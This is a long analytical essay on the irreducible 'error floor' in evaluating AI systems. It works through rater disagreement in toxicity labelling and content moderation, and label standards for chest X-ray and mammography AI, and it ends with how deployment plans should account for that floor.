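When six of ten labellers call a comment toxic, it falls in a band where people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 17.6%. The equation used for the third law office then puts the share of people whose settled answer is "toxic" at about 65%, leaving about 35% whose settled answer is "not toxic". Of the labels, 54% are settled "toxic" answers, 28% are settled "not toxic" answers and 18% are slips.

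A program that marks the comment "toxic" gets full credit under ordinary scoring because it matches the majority, but only 65% under the new scoring. The comment's contribution to the error floor falls from 40% to 35%, so slips account for only 5 percentage points. If the slip rate were 40%, slips could explain the whole split, as in the careless law office.

To see how much disagreement limits any program, the team scored a hypothetical one that always gives the majority's answer. It would be rated perfect under ordinary scoring.

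| Task | Measure | Against the recorded labels | Against settled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Toxic comments | Recall | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Photographs in ten classes | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

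The recall of 0.494 means that about half of settled "toxic" answers concern comments that most people do not find toxic. The loss is much smaller for the less contested tasks. The loss for photographs may be overstated, since the floor Jeong and colleagues calculated from the same CIFAR-10H labels was 4.56%, less than half of the 9.9% implied here. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

A toxicity classifier from a public competition may still have had room to improve. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 when it was scored against individual people's judgments, close to the 0.734 of an imaginary program that always gives the majority's answer. Gordon and colleagues describe that program's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true for accuracy but not for AUC, which measures how well a program ranks comments. Suppose half of all comments offend nobody and the other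 half each offend 40% of people. A program that gives the majority's answer marks nothing as toxic and has an AUC of 0.5, while one that ranks the second kind above the first has an AUC of 0.81.

The adjustment also removes only part of the noise. The team checked it on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, so that their most common answer was known. The adjustment brought accuracy only 27% closer to the score against those answers, and AUC 36% closer. The credibility result is the weakest, because it comes from 50 articles and 26 crowd workers who never labelled anything twice. The team had to guess the workers' slip rate from how predictable their answers were. On toxic comments, where both methods were available, guessing this way raised the AUC from 0.734 to 0.806.

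### Predicting individuals and choosing a jury

A platform that knows 35% of people would disagree with a decision still has to choose whose judgment to follow. *Jury Learning* lets the operator make that choice. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment, using the text, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater's past answers. The operator then specifies a jury of, say, twelve people with a chosen mix of gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws many juries that fit, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

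In a test on 550 comments with ten raters each, Gordon and colleagues' model predicted the average rating with an error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier. They also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the typical mix of raters in the original dataset, and using them changed the outcome for 14% of comments. A better model could not determine which outcome was right for those comments, because the difference came entirely from the moderators' choice of jurors.

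Knowing who the rater is adds information, as the CT scan does in the fracture clinic, so it can lower the error floor for predicting that person's judgment. This helps a service that gives each user a personal filter. It helps much less when one decision applies to everyone, because some people will still disagree with the decision even if the system predicted their judgments accurately.

Later work has explored how much the system needs to know about a person. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) used the same ratings and also reached an average miss of 0.61, down from 0.75 with the text alone. It concludes that demographic data add little once the survey answers are known. This fits three of its four models, for which guessed demographics did about as well as real ones. For the best model, real demographics reduced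 the miss from 0.66 to 0.61. Differences this small may be noise, since adding survey answers to the same model's record of past ratings made it slightly worse.

### Do expert moderators agree?

A platform could object that opinions are irrelevant because its reviewers are trained to apply a precise policy. The experiment with 200 tweets supports this objection, as does the way large platforms work. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for applying content policies, explains that frontline reviewers are mostly not allowed to use discretion, and that policies grow longer as policy writers try to cover every special case. The guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long.

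*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarises two audits in which pairs of volunteer Reddit moderators, who enforce the rules of their own communities, judged the same comments. The moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one audit (kappa 0.46) and on 13% of 134 in the other. These rates imply error floors of 13–23% and 7–13%, well above the 3–6% for annotators with detailed guidelines. The moderators' answers differed more often, 28% and 26% of the time, from what had actually happened to the comments on Reddit.

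Many Reddit moderators have little training and short rules, so the audits do not refute the objection. One moderator told interviewers that the only instruction was to do whatever seemed to make the community better. Such moderators are more like the annotators with a short definition than reviewers with a 300-page manual. The audits show, however, that experience with a community's rules is not enough to produce the level of agreement that detailed guidelines can.

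In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million actions from the logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that 13.54% belonged to cases where at least two moderators had made conflicting decisions. Many of these moderators were bots. By one count, 87% of the disputes began with a bot's decision and ended with a person's, but by another, 54% of the disputed actions came from cases that involved only people. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much people disagreed with each other. The logs also omit any disagreement that went unrecorded because no second moderator reviewed the case.

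When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, but nobody checked who was right, so it could also mean that senior moderators feel freer to overrule others.

Koshy and colleagues built Venire to find disagreements before they cause inconsistent decisions. It predicts how each member of a moderation team would vote on a comment and recommends a panel when it expects a split. In a simulation on toxicity ratings, sending a third of the comments to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, in which crowd workers applied a real Reddit rule, reaching that level required sending 60% to panels. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) trains a single model to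 predict both toxicity and disagreement, and lets moderators choose how much predicted disagreement triggers a review. Both systems resemble Chow's rule, under which a system abstains when its best answer is too likely to be wrong.

Panels make the outcome depend somewhat less on who is on duty. If 70% of moderators would remove a comment, two moderators working alone reach different decisions 42% of the time, and two panels of three do so 34% of the time. The 30% who would have kept the comment still disagree with its removal.

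### Language models as moderators

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, on 24,000 of the Reddit cases. Each model had to predict the final decision from the comment and the community's name, description and rules. Llama 70B performed best. Random guessing would give a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals, of about 0.5 on this balanced sample.

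| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, people only | about 0.51 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | about 0.51 |

The model did no better than guessing on disputes between people, but this does not show that those cases are at their error floor. It did just as badly on undisputed cases with a bot, where ambiguity is an unlikely explanation. Moderators and bots remove some comments because the account is new or the whole discussion is under review, and neither fact appears in the text. This missing information probably explains much of the failure in both kinds of case. The models were also modest by the standards of late 2026, but a stronger one would still lack those facts.

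*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested two models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, that had received the complete moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When the models made the same decision, they tended to cite the same rules, and when they differed, they relied on different parts of the policy. Two of the paper's authors then independently judged which model had the better case. They agreed on the decisions with a kappa of only 0.27, and overall they preferred gemma4's use of the policy in 51% of the models' disagreements.

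The split between the two judges is a sign that a written policy still leaves some cases open, but it is a poor estimate of how many. The judges saw only posts on which the models had already disagreed, and two people are too few to show whether trained reviewers would split in the same way.

### What reversed decisions reveal

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, and their appeals have produced the largest public record of reversed decisions. In the Act's first two years, users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent out-of-court settlement bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed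 in the first half of 2025. In that period, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, so the standard for a correct decision was nearly always a written policy.

The rates for hate speech are higher still. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, from April 2025 to March 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70%. Overall figures from such bodies need careful interpretation. In the centre's first report, more than three-quarters of the decisions went against the platforms, but TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that this includes cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the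 content.

The reversal rate on appeal is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal against decisions they think are wrong. If a platform removes 1,000 comments, users appeal against 100 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 30, the reversal rate is 30%, but the appeals have exposed mistakes in only 3% of removals. The other 900 removals may contain many more mistakes or none.

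Like vote shares, reversal rates are a poor estimate of the floor because they mix mistakes with honest disagreement. If reviewers reverse 30% of appealed removals, the cause could be a faulty filter whose mistakes all reviewers recognize, in which case the floor is zero. But the same rate could arise without any mistakes if 30% of reviewers would keep each comment, and then the floor is 30%. Appeals can also bring in new facts, such as the user's explanation of a joke, so a reversed decision may have been the best one possible with the information available at the time.

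Many reversals in the Reddit logs seem to correct plain mistakes. In 95% of the disputed cases where a bot acted first, it had removed the comment. One filter for racist language caught a comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor". Another, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". Any competent reader and most current language models could have avoided these errors.

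Platforms must also publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The meaning of such a rate depends on who decided which answers were correct. If a platform checks its system against its own reviewers, mistakes that both make will not count as errors, and neither will a policy that most users reject.

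To estimate its floor, a platform would have to start with a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Several trained reviewers would judge each case blind. Having some of them judge the same cases again later would separate their slips from disagreement about the policy, which the platform could reduce by rewriting the policy. The platform would also have to ask a sample of users to find out how many would still object.

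## Radiology: what the image can and cannot show

Radiology has an advantage over content moderation because a later test can often show whether a reader was right. But developers usually score programs that read X-rays against something easier to obtain. The accuracy a company reports may measure how often its program agrees with the report a radiologist wrote at the time, with a panel that labelled the film later, or with the result of a CT scan or biopsy.

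Each of these reference standards has its own error floor. Suppose 100 patients have chest films with the same faint patch. The radiologists who write the original reports diagnose pneumonia in 80 of them, because they know which patients have a fever. In a panel of radiologists who see only the film, 10% would diagnose pneumonia. CT scans later confirm pneumonia in 60 patients. A program given only the film must give the same answer for all 100 patients. Its best answer is "pneumonia" when scored against the reports or the CT scans, and the floor is 20% for the reports and 40% for the CT scans. Its best answer is "no pneumonia" when scored against a randomly chosen panel member, and the floor is 10%. The panel gives the lowest floor, but a program that reaches it misses all 60 cases of pneumonia confirmed by CT.

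### Labels taken from reports

Most large collections of chest X-rays take their labels from radiology reports, because having radiologists reread hundreds of thousands of films would cost too much. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 films from Stanford Hospital, popularised a set of 14 labels that includes pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and support devices (tubes, wires and pacemakers). Its software searches each report for mentions of a finding, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines them into one label per finding.

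The labelling software makes mistakes that a careful reader of the report would not. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia. Two radiologists audited a sample of software-generated labels for the paper and disagreed with a substantial number. These mistakes are label noise, and better software could remove them.

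*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much labels from images and labels from reports disagree, even when people read the reports. At Cambridge University Hospitals, two consultant radiologists labelled 650 films without seeing the reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The two consultants also labelled the 650 reports without seeing the films. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive labels from the images were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive labels from the reports were negative on the images.

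The direction of disagreement between the panel and the reports depended on the finding. Of the 165 films that the panel labelled positive for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), 123 had no positive label in the report. For consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), 93 of the 148 films with positive reports had no positive label from the panel. A program that reproduced the panel's labels exactly would therefore have only 25% precision for atelectasis and 37% recall for consolidation when scored against the reports.

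The senior radiologist attributed many of the conflicts to missing history. Someone who sees only the film may call a dense area "lung opacity", while a radiologist who knows why the patient came in can call it consolidation. A program that reads only films also lacks that history, which raises its error floor when it is measured against the reports.

The two consultants agreed almost perfectly on which reports recorded consolidation (kappa 0.94), so an error floor estimated from their repeated labels would be close to zero. However, that floor is for a program that reads the reports, not the images. Agreement between the report labels and the image labels was much lower (kappa about 0.22). Repeated labels can be used to estimate a program's floor only if the labellers had the same input as the program.

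A single report can supply two different reference standards, because radiologists usually describe the image in a "findings" section and interpret it in an "impression" section. When Fytas and colleagues labelled the two sections separately for 735 films from a Boston hospital, kappa between the two sets of labels averaged 0.31 over four findings.

The choice of labels also changed how good the models looked. Fytas and colleagues tested 21 models, several of them in more than one version. For consolidation, the average AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the reports, and the model that came first against the image labels came 13th against the reports. For pleural effusion, which radiologists can usually recognise without any history, the ranking hardly changed. The strongest models scored close together, so small differences were enough to reorder them. One model came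 first on average over four findings with either set of labels, but a hospital buying a program for a single finding could still pick a different product depending on the labels.

### Agreement between radiologists

The evidence for the floor against a panel comes from films that several radiologists have read. For *CheXthought*, probably the largest such collection, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries as they talked through 50,312 Stanford films, then converted the transcripts into the 14 CheXpert labels. Of these films, 22,712 had at least two readers.

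| Finding | Kappa between readers |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.92 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.89 |
| Consolidation | 0.61 |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 |
| Pleural other | 0.23 |

"Pleural other" covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the membrane around the lungs. Readers tended to name the specific change instead of using the umbrella term, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that vague labels cause more disagreement than rare diseases do. Agreement on fractures supports this, since fractures are also rare but had a kappa of 0.70. Splitting "pleural other" into its parts would probably remove much of the disagreement, although nobody relabelled the films to check. For pneumonia, the patient's history would probably help more than a sharper definition, because the diagnosis depends on symptoms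 and laboratory tests as well as the image.

Readers can agree and still be wrong. They agreed almost perfectly about pneumothorax, yet they mentioned only 55% of the cases recorded in the original reports. They may all have overlooked the same small pockets of air, or the original radiologists may have used information that was not on the film.

Agreement is even harder to interpret when the readers start from the same suggestions. To build the Radiological Society of North America's REVEAL-CXR benchmark, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, used language models to extract labels from the reports on 1,000 films. Three chest specialists from a pool of 17 then checked each list of labels against the film. In 619 cases the majority did not fully accept the list. That proportion overstates the error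 rate per label, because the lists averaged 2.2 labels and one wrong or missing label was enough for a specialist to object. The team also had to count "agree mostly" as disagreement, because the specialists had not used that option consistently.

Kappa in this study was above 0.7 for nine findings and 0.48 for airspace opacity. These figures are flattering, since they seem to compare each specialist with a majority that includes the specialist's own vote. Three people who answered by tossing coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5. The specialists' agreement on airspace opacity may therefore have been no better than chance. (The comparison is rough, because the team could compile majority lists for only 681 films.)

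The benchmark leaves out the most contested films. Wei and colleagues chose its 200 films from the 381 for which at least two of the three specialists accepted the whole list. The error floor is probably much lower on those 381 than on the other 619, so a program's score on the benchmark is a poor guide to its performance in routine work.

### Scores by level of agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, examine how an expert scores when the reference standard is a majority vote. In their model, if a share $p$ of radiologists gives the majority answer on a film, an expert's expected accuracy on that film is also $p$. When five radiologists split three to two, $p$ is 0.6, and an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 out of 100 such films. Random guessing would average 50%, compared with the expert's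 60%, so these films can hardly distinguish an expert from a novice.

Rare findings make the expert look even worse on F1. If a share $m$ of the films is positive, the expected score is

$$\text{F1}=\frac{2mp}{2mp+1-p}$$

With $p=0.9$ and 1% of films positive, a perfectly typical expert has an F1 of 0.15.

The team checked the coin model on 500 CheXpert films for which five radiologists had independently judged nine findings. They scored three other radiologists and four AI models (three versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1) against the majority judgment of the five. On average, the three radiologists matched the majority on 95% of the films when the five had been unanimous and on 63% when they had split three to two, close to what the coin model predicts.

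| Finding | Votes | Films | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| Support devices | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% |
| Lung opacity | 4–1 | 125 | 83% | 82% |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% |

This breakdown helps show how much of a program's error is reducible. Gemini 3 was wrong about support devices on 28% of the 500 films, and the unanimous films account for 19 of those 28 percentage points. The error floor on those films must be close to zero, because the other three radiologists got nearly all of them right, so a better model could remove most of the 19 points. For lung opacity, Gemini 3's error was 19%, and only about 6 points came from unanimous films.

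The paper's most striking example, cardiomegaly, is less convincing. Gemini 3's F1 was only 2 points below the radiologists' over all films, but 35 points below on the 162 unanimous films. Only six of those 162 were positive, so the F1 gap depends on a few cases. The accuracy gap was 7 points both on the unanimous films and on those where the vote was four to one.

Elangovan and colleagues also go too far when they write that any classifier, human or machine, should expect to score about 60% on films that split three to two. Suppose 75% of all radiologists would give the same answer on a film, but a panel of five splits three to two. The panel's majority will give that answer 75% of the time. A program that always gives that answer would therefore score 75%, while a sixth radiologist would score 62.5% on average, about what the three radiologists in the study scored.

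Averaging the minority shares over the 500 films gives rough floors of 8% for support devices, 13% for lung opacity and 19% for cardiomegaly, all somewhat too low because there were only five votes per film. The cardiomegaly floor is hard to reconcile with CheXthought. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.25 between any two of the five radiologists, against 0.89 in CheXthought, although both studies used Stanford films. For lung opacity, the five radiologists agreed slightly better than CheXthought's readers did (0.55 against 0.44). The two groups worked differently. CheXthought's readers spoke freely and often cited the patient's history, while the five radiologists gave a verdict on every finding. Nobody has tested which difference matters, so a hospital that used either study's floor for cardiomegaly could be wrong by a factor of four or more.

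### Findings that the film does not show

CT scans can reveal disease that every reader of the film missed. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, studied 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria who had a chest film and a CT scan within two weeks of each other, or within two days for conditions that change quickly. Radiologists used the CT scan to establish which of seven abnormalities each patient had, then marked each one as visible or not visible on the film. The commercial program they tested missed 158 of the 698 visible findings (23%), with miss rates from 9% for fractures to 36% for atelectasis.

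The multicentre study gives no total for the findings that were not visible. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) give one for a hospital in Ankara that took part in that study, in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*. For 1,707 films, CT confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, and the researchers judged 1,592 of them (44.6%) not visible on the film.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how many of a program's misses no reader could catch from the film, assuming the program misses everything that is not visible.

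| Finding | Not visible on the film | Visible but missed by the program | Share of all misses that are not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 45% | 23% | 78% |
| Nodule | 75% | 23% | 93% |
| Fracture | 46% | 9% | 90% |
| Pneumothorax | 23% | 10% | 76% |
| Pleural effusion | 29% | 16% | 72% |

About three-quarters of the misses would therefore remain even if the program found everything that radiologists can see. Only another input would remove them, as with the fracture clinic's CT scans. The estimate is approximate because one study counted individual abnormalities and the other counted examinations, and each had fewer than 30 cases for the pneumothorax row. Patients who have a CT scan are also sicker than most people who have a chest film.

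Many of these misses may not matter much. About 70% of the findings counted as not visible were nodules smaller than 6 mm, thin strips of collapsed lung or small effusions, which the protocol set aside partly because they rarely affect treatment. Nodules under 6 mm were counted as not visible by rule, without anyone judging the individual film. That rule is stricter than the evidence supports, since Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists detected 14% of 5 mm nodules. Among the 350 larger nodules, 155 (44%) were not visible.

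A more basic problem is that people decided what was visible. They had already seen the CT scan, and hindsight probably led them to mark too few findings as "not visible". But a program might detect some of the findings they did mark that way, using patterns that people don't notice. Neither team could have discovered this. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues removed such findings from the analysis, so a program that detected one got no credit. Basar and colleagues counted such a detection as a false alarm, so some of the program's 91 false alarms for nodules may have been real nodules. The radiologists also decided by consensus, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed about what was visible.

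A better test would compare the program's scores on films with a "not visible" nodule and on films from patients without a nodule. If the scores differed, the films would contain information the radiologists had not seen. The two groups would need to be otherwise similar, because a program can also detect signs of general illness.

Comparing CT scans with ordinary readings of chest films avoids having to judge whether an abnormality was visible on the film, but it doesn't show why each one was missed. *The Utility of Computed Tomography of the Chest*, a study of 50 patients with acute leukaemia, found abnormal CT scans in 14 of the 17 patients whose chest films were normal. In four of the 14, the abnormality was clinically unimportant.

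### What radiologists' labels can leave out

The best-known evidence that an image can contain information its labels miss comes from knee X-rays. Doctors use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale to grade osteoarthritis on an X-ray from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, which had led some doctors to look for causes outside the knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported, instead of the radiologist's grade, from the X-rays. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

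Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the unexplained pain came from changes in the knee that the standard grades miss. If so, an error floor for predicting pain from the grades would be too high for a program that uses the X-ray. The result doesn't mean that the network could predict an individual patient's pain accurately, since 43% is a share of the gap in pain between two groups.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied Pierson's data. The networks predicted better than chance whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. A knee X-ray cannot show diet directly, so the networks probably used traces of the patient's sex or race, the clinic or the X-ray machine. A network that predicts pain could use the same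 traces. This would lower the error floor for the patients and clinics in the data, but the gain could disappear at another hospital.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

Breast screening results can be checked against outcomes on a large scale, because women return for another mammogram after two or three years and cancer registries record tumours found in the meantime. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a negative screening but before the next appointment. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists dense breast tissue, tumours that show only minor signs, and reader error among the reasons screening misses cancers. Some tumours also grow after the screening.

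Without such follow-up, an evaluation can rely only on the radiologists' decisions. Elangovan and colleagues applied their method to about 200,000 examinations from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, and used the doctors' majority verdict as the reference standard. They had no other radiologists to score, so they simulated one by drawing answers at random from the same doctors' verdicts. The simulated radiologist therefore always scored 100% on unanimous cases. The AI program scored 42 points lower than the simulated radiologist on those cases and 25 points lower on cases where the doctors had disagreed. Because the reference standard came from the doctors' own verdicts, these gaps don't show whether the AI or the doctors were right about cancer.

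The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the help of an AI program. The program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its risk score and supported their reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the results.

| | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
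| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers made up 26% of all known cancers in the standard group. If the trial had used the radiologists' decisions as the reference standard, each of them would have counted as a correct negative.

Even after follow-up, it is uncertain how much AI improved sensitivity. Reading with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, and the confidence interval for that reduction includes zero. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 1.2 more known cancers per 1,000. If all the extra cancers were harmless tumours that would never have caused symptoms, the AI group's sensitivity for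 the rest was about 77%, a gain of about 3 points over standard reading. If they were all dangerous tumours that the standard group also had but nobody had found yet, standard reading caught only 63%, and the gain was about 18 points.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the optimistic reading because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have done harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

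The length of follow-up also affects the labels. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, allowed up to 39 months because women there are screened every three years. It also added interval cancers to match national records, since the local databases were incomplete. Longer follow-up reveals more missed cancers, but it also adds tumours that did not exist when the mammogram was taken, which no reader could have found.

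*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* estimates how many interval cancers a reader could have found. Radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and judged 8 of the cancers (17%) to be plain misses. Another 10 (22%) showed small but significant signs, 9 (20%) showed only non-specific signs, and 19 (41%) showed nothing. With so few cases, the true share showing nothing could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%. The radiologists knew that every woman had developed cancer, so hindsight probably helped them see signs.

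An AI program gave 27 of these 46 examinations an intermediate or high risk score, but it marked the right place in only 16 of them. In the other 11, it marked a spot where there was no cancer. A high score therefore does not show that the program detected the tumour, which matters for claims such as the one in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that a widely used program correctly classifies about half of interval cancers.

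*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The study suggests that the accuracy of AI on its own may have reached a plateau, since several programs have an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93. Some of the remaining error is surely unavoidable for any reader of the mammogram. But the programs may also share a weakness. For example, if their developers trained them mainly on cancers that radiologists had already found, a program trained on more interval cancers could do better.

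## Deployment plans that count on better models

When the developers of the Norwegian screening program released a new version, it did better on the cancers that radiologists had already found and no better on interval cancers. A clinic that had bought the older version to catch interval cancers, expecting updates to improve it, would have gained nothing from the update. Plans of this kind rest on an argument with four steps:

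1. The system makes too many mistakes today.
2. Models are improving quickly.
3. The system's error rate will therefore soon fall below the tolerable level.
4. The organisation should therefore deploy the system now, or design its process around the system it expects to have.

People who build software with AI openly plan for better models. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny, who works at Anthropic, says "We build for the model six months from now". He advises founders to look for tasks that models do badly today, because models will get good at them. Anthropic's *Q&A* with the finance company Ramp describes Ramp engineers who also refuse to build for today's model.

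This advice suits software, because a team can test whether its code works and replace whatever fails. Cherny says that no part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is more than six months old. A hospital that has reorganised its reading rooms, or a platform that has dismissed its moderators, can't redo those changes every six months.

The first two steps are often true, but the third does not follow from them. Better models remove only reducible error, so the argument holds only if the error floor is below the tolerable level.

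### How a good trend can mislead

Suppose the error rate of a program that reads X-rays fell from 24% to 12% over the past year. If the floor is 8%, the reducible error fell from 16 points to 4. At the same pace, it will fall to 1 point next year and a quarter of a point the year after, for total error rates of 9% and 8.25%. A manager who expects the total error rate to halve again will predict 6% next year, which the program can never reach even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

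### The tolerance test

Suppose an organisation's system has an error rate of 12%, the organisation can tolerate 6%, and it estimates the floor at 5% to 10%. Better models can reduce the error rate to 6% only if the floor is between 5% and 6%, at the bottom of the estimated range. If the floor is 10%, the best possible model would lower the error rate by only 2 points when the plan needs 6.

Even then, the models have to remove nearly all of the reducible error. If $E$ is the current error, $T$ the tolerable error and $F$ the floor, the share of reducible error that must disappear is

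$$\frac{E-T}{E-F}$$

The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that new models halve the reducible error every year.

| Floor | Most that any model can gain | Share of reducible error that must go | Time to reach 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 points | 50% | 1 year |
| 3% | 9 points | 67% | 1.6 years |
| 5% | 7 points | 86% | 2.8 years |
| 5.5% | 6.5 points | 92% | 3.7 years |
| 6% | 6 points | 100% | never |
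| 10% | 2 points | more than exists | never |

A floor just below the tolerance also delays success. With a floor of 5%, the plan takes almost three times as long as it would if all errors were reducible, so an organisation that planned for one year of errors above the tolerance would have nearly three.

If every floor between 5% and 10% is equally likely, the chance that it is below 6% is one in five. If future models remove 90% of the reducible error, which would be a very good result, the floor has to be 5.3% or lower, and the chance of that is about 7%. An estimated range seldom justifies treating all its values as equally likely, but an organisation that expects a floor near the bottom should be able to explain why.

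The test works only if all three numbers use the same reference standard and the same mix of cases. In the fracture clinic with the software fault, the floor measured against the faulty records is 12.4%, but the best program misjudges only 8.2% of the bones. If the clinic's tolerance refers to misjudged bones, the clinic should compare that tolerance with the 8.2%.

### When the range straddles the tolerance

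The organisation's first option is to measure the floor more precisely, which helps if the true value is far from the tolerance. In the fracture clinic, 20 readings of each of 300 films gave an estimate with a standard error of 0.8 points, which is enough to distinguish a floor of 5% from one of 10%, but not from one of 6%. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points would take about 3,000 films and 60,000 readings, and the estimate would still be about half a point too low unless the analyst corrected for having only 20 readers. When the floor is within about a point of the tolerance, it is better to spend the money on lowering the floor.

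Lowering the floor starts with finding which cases produce it. In the clinic, a tenth of the films accounted for more than half of the 8.2% floor, and giving those patients CT scans lowered it to about 4.7%. A plan to reach 6% error then has a margin of about 1.3 points.

An organisation can also separate the commitments it can undo from those it can't. It can run the system alongside its staff and score every new model on a fixed set of carefully judged cases. If the error rate on those cases goes from 12% to 10% to 9.5%, the gains are shrinking while the rate is still well above 6%. That is a reason to check the labels and inputs before the next release, although shrinking gains don't prove that the error rate has reached the floor.

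Overestimating and underestimating the floor are both harmful. Suppose an organisation handles 100,000 cases a year, its staff get 9% of them wrong, and it can tolerate an error rate of 6%. If it believes the floor is 5% when it is really 10%, it deploys the system and waits for better models. Even the best possible model would make 10,000 errors a year, which is 4,000 more than the organisation can tolerate and 1,000 more than its staff made.

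If it believes the floor is 10% when the true floor is 5%, it abandons a system that could have reached an error rate of about 5.7% after models removed 90% of the reducible error. It then misses the chance to avoid about 3,300 errors a year. This mistake is harder to notice because nobody records the errors that an unbuilt system would have prevented.

### Snoopy, a check before building

Renggli and colleagues built a system called Snoopy to answer a narrower question, whether a dataset is good enough for any model to reach a target accuracy. The user supplies labelled cases and a target, and Snoopy returns "realistic" or "unrealistic". It works in five steps:

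1. Split the cases into a large training part and a smaller test part.
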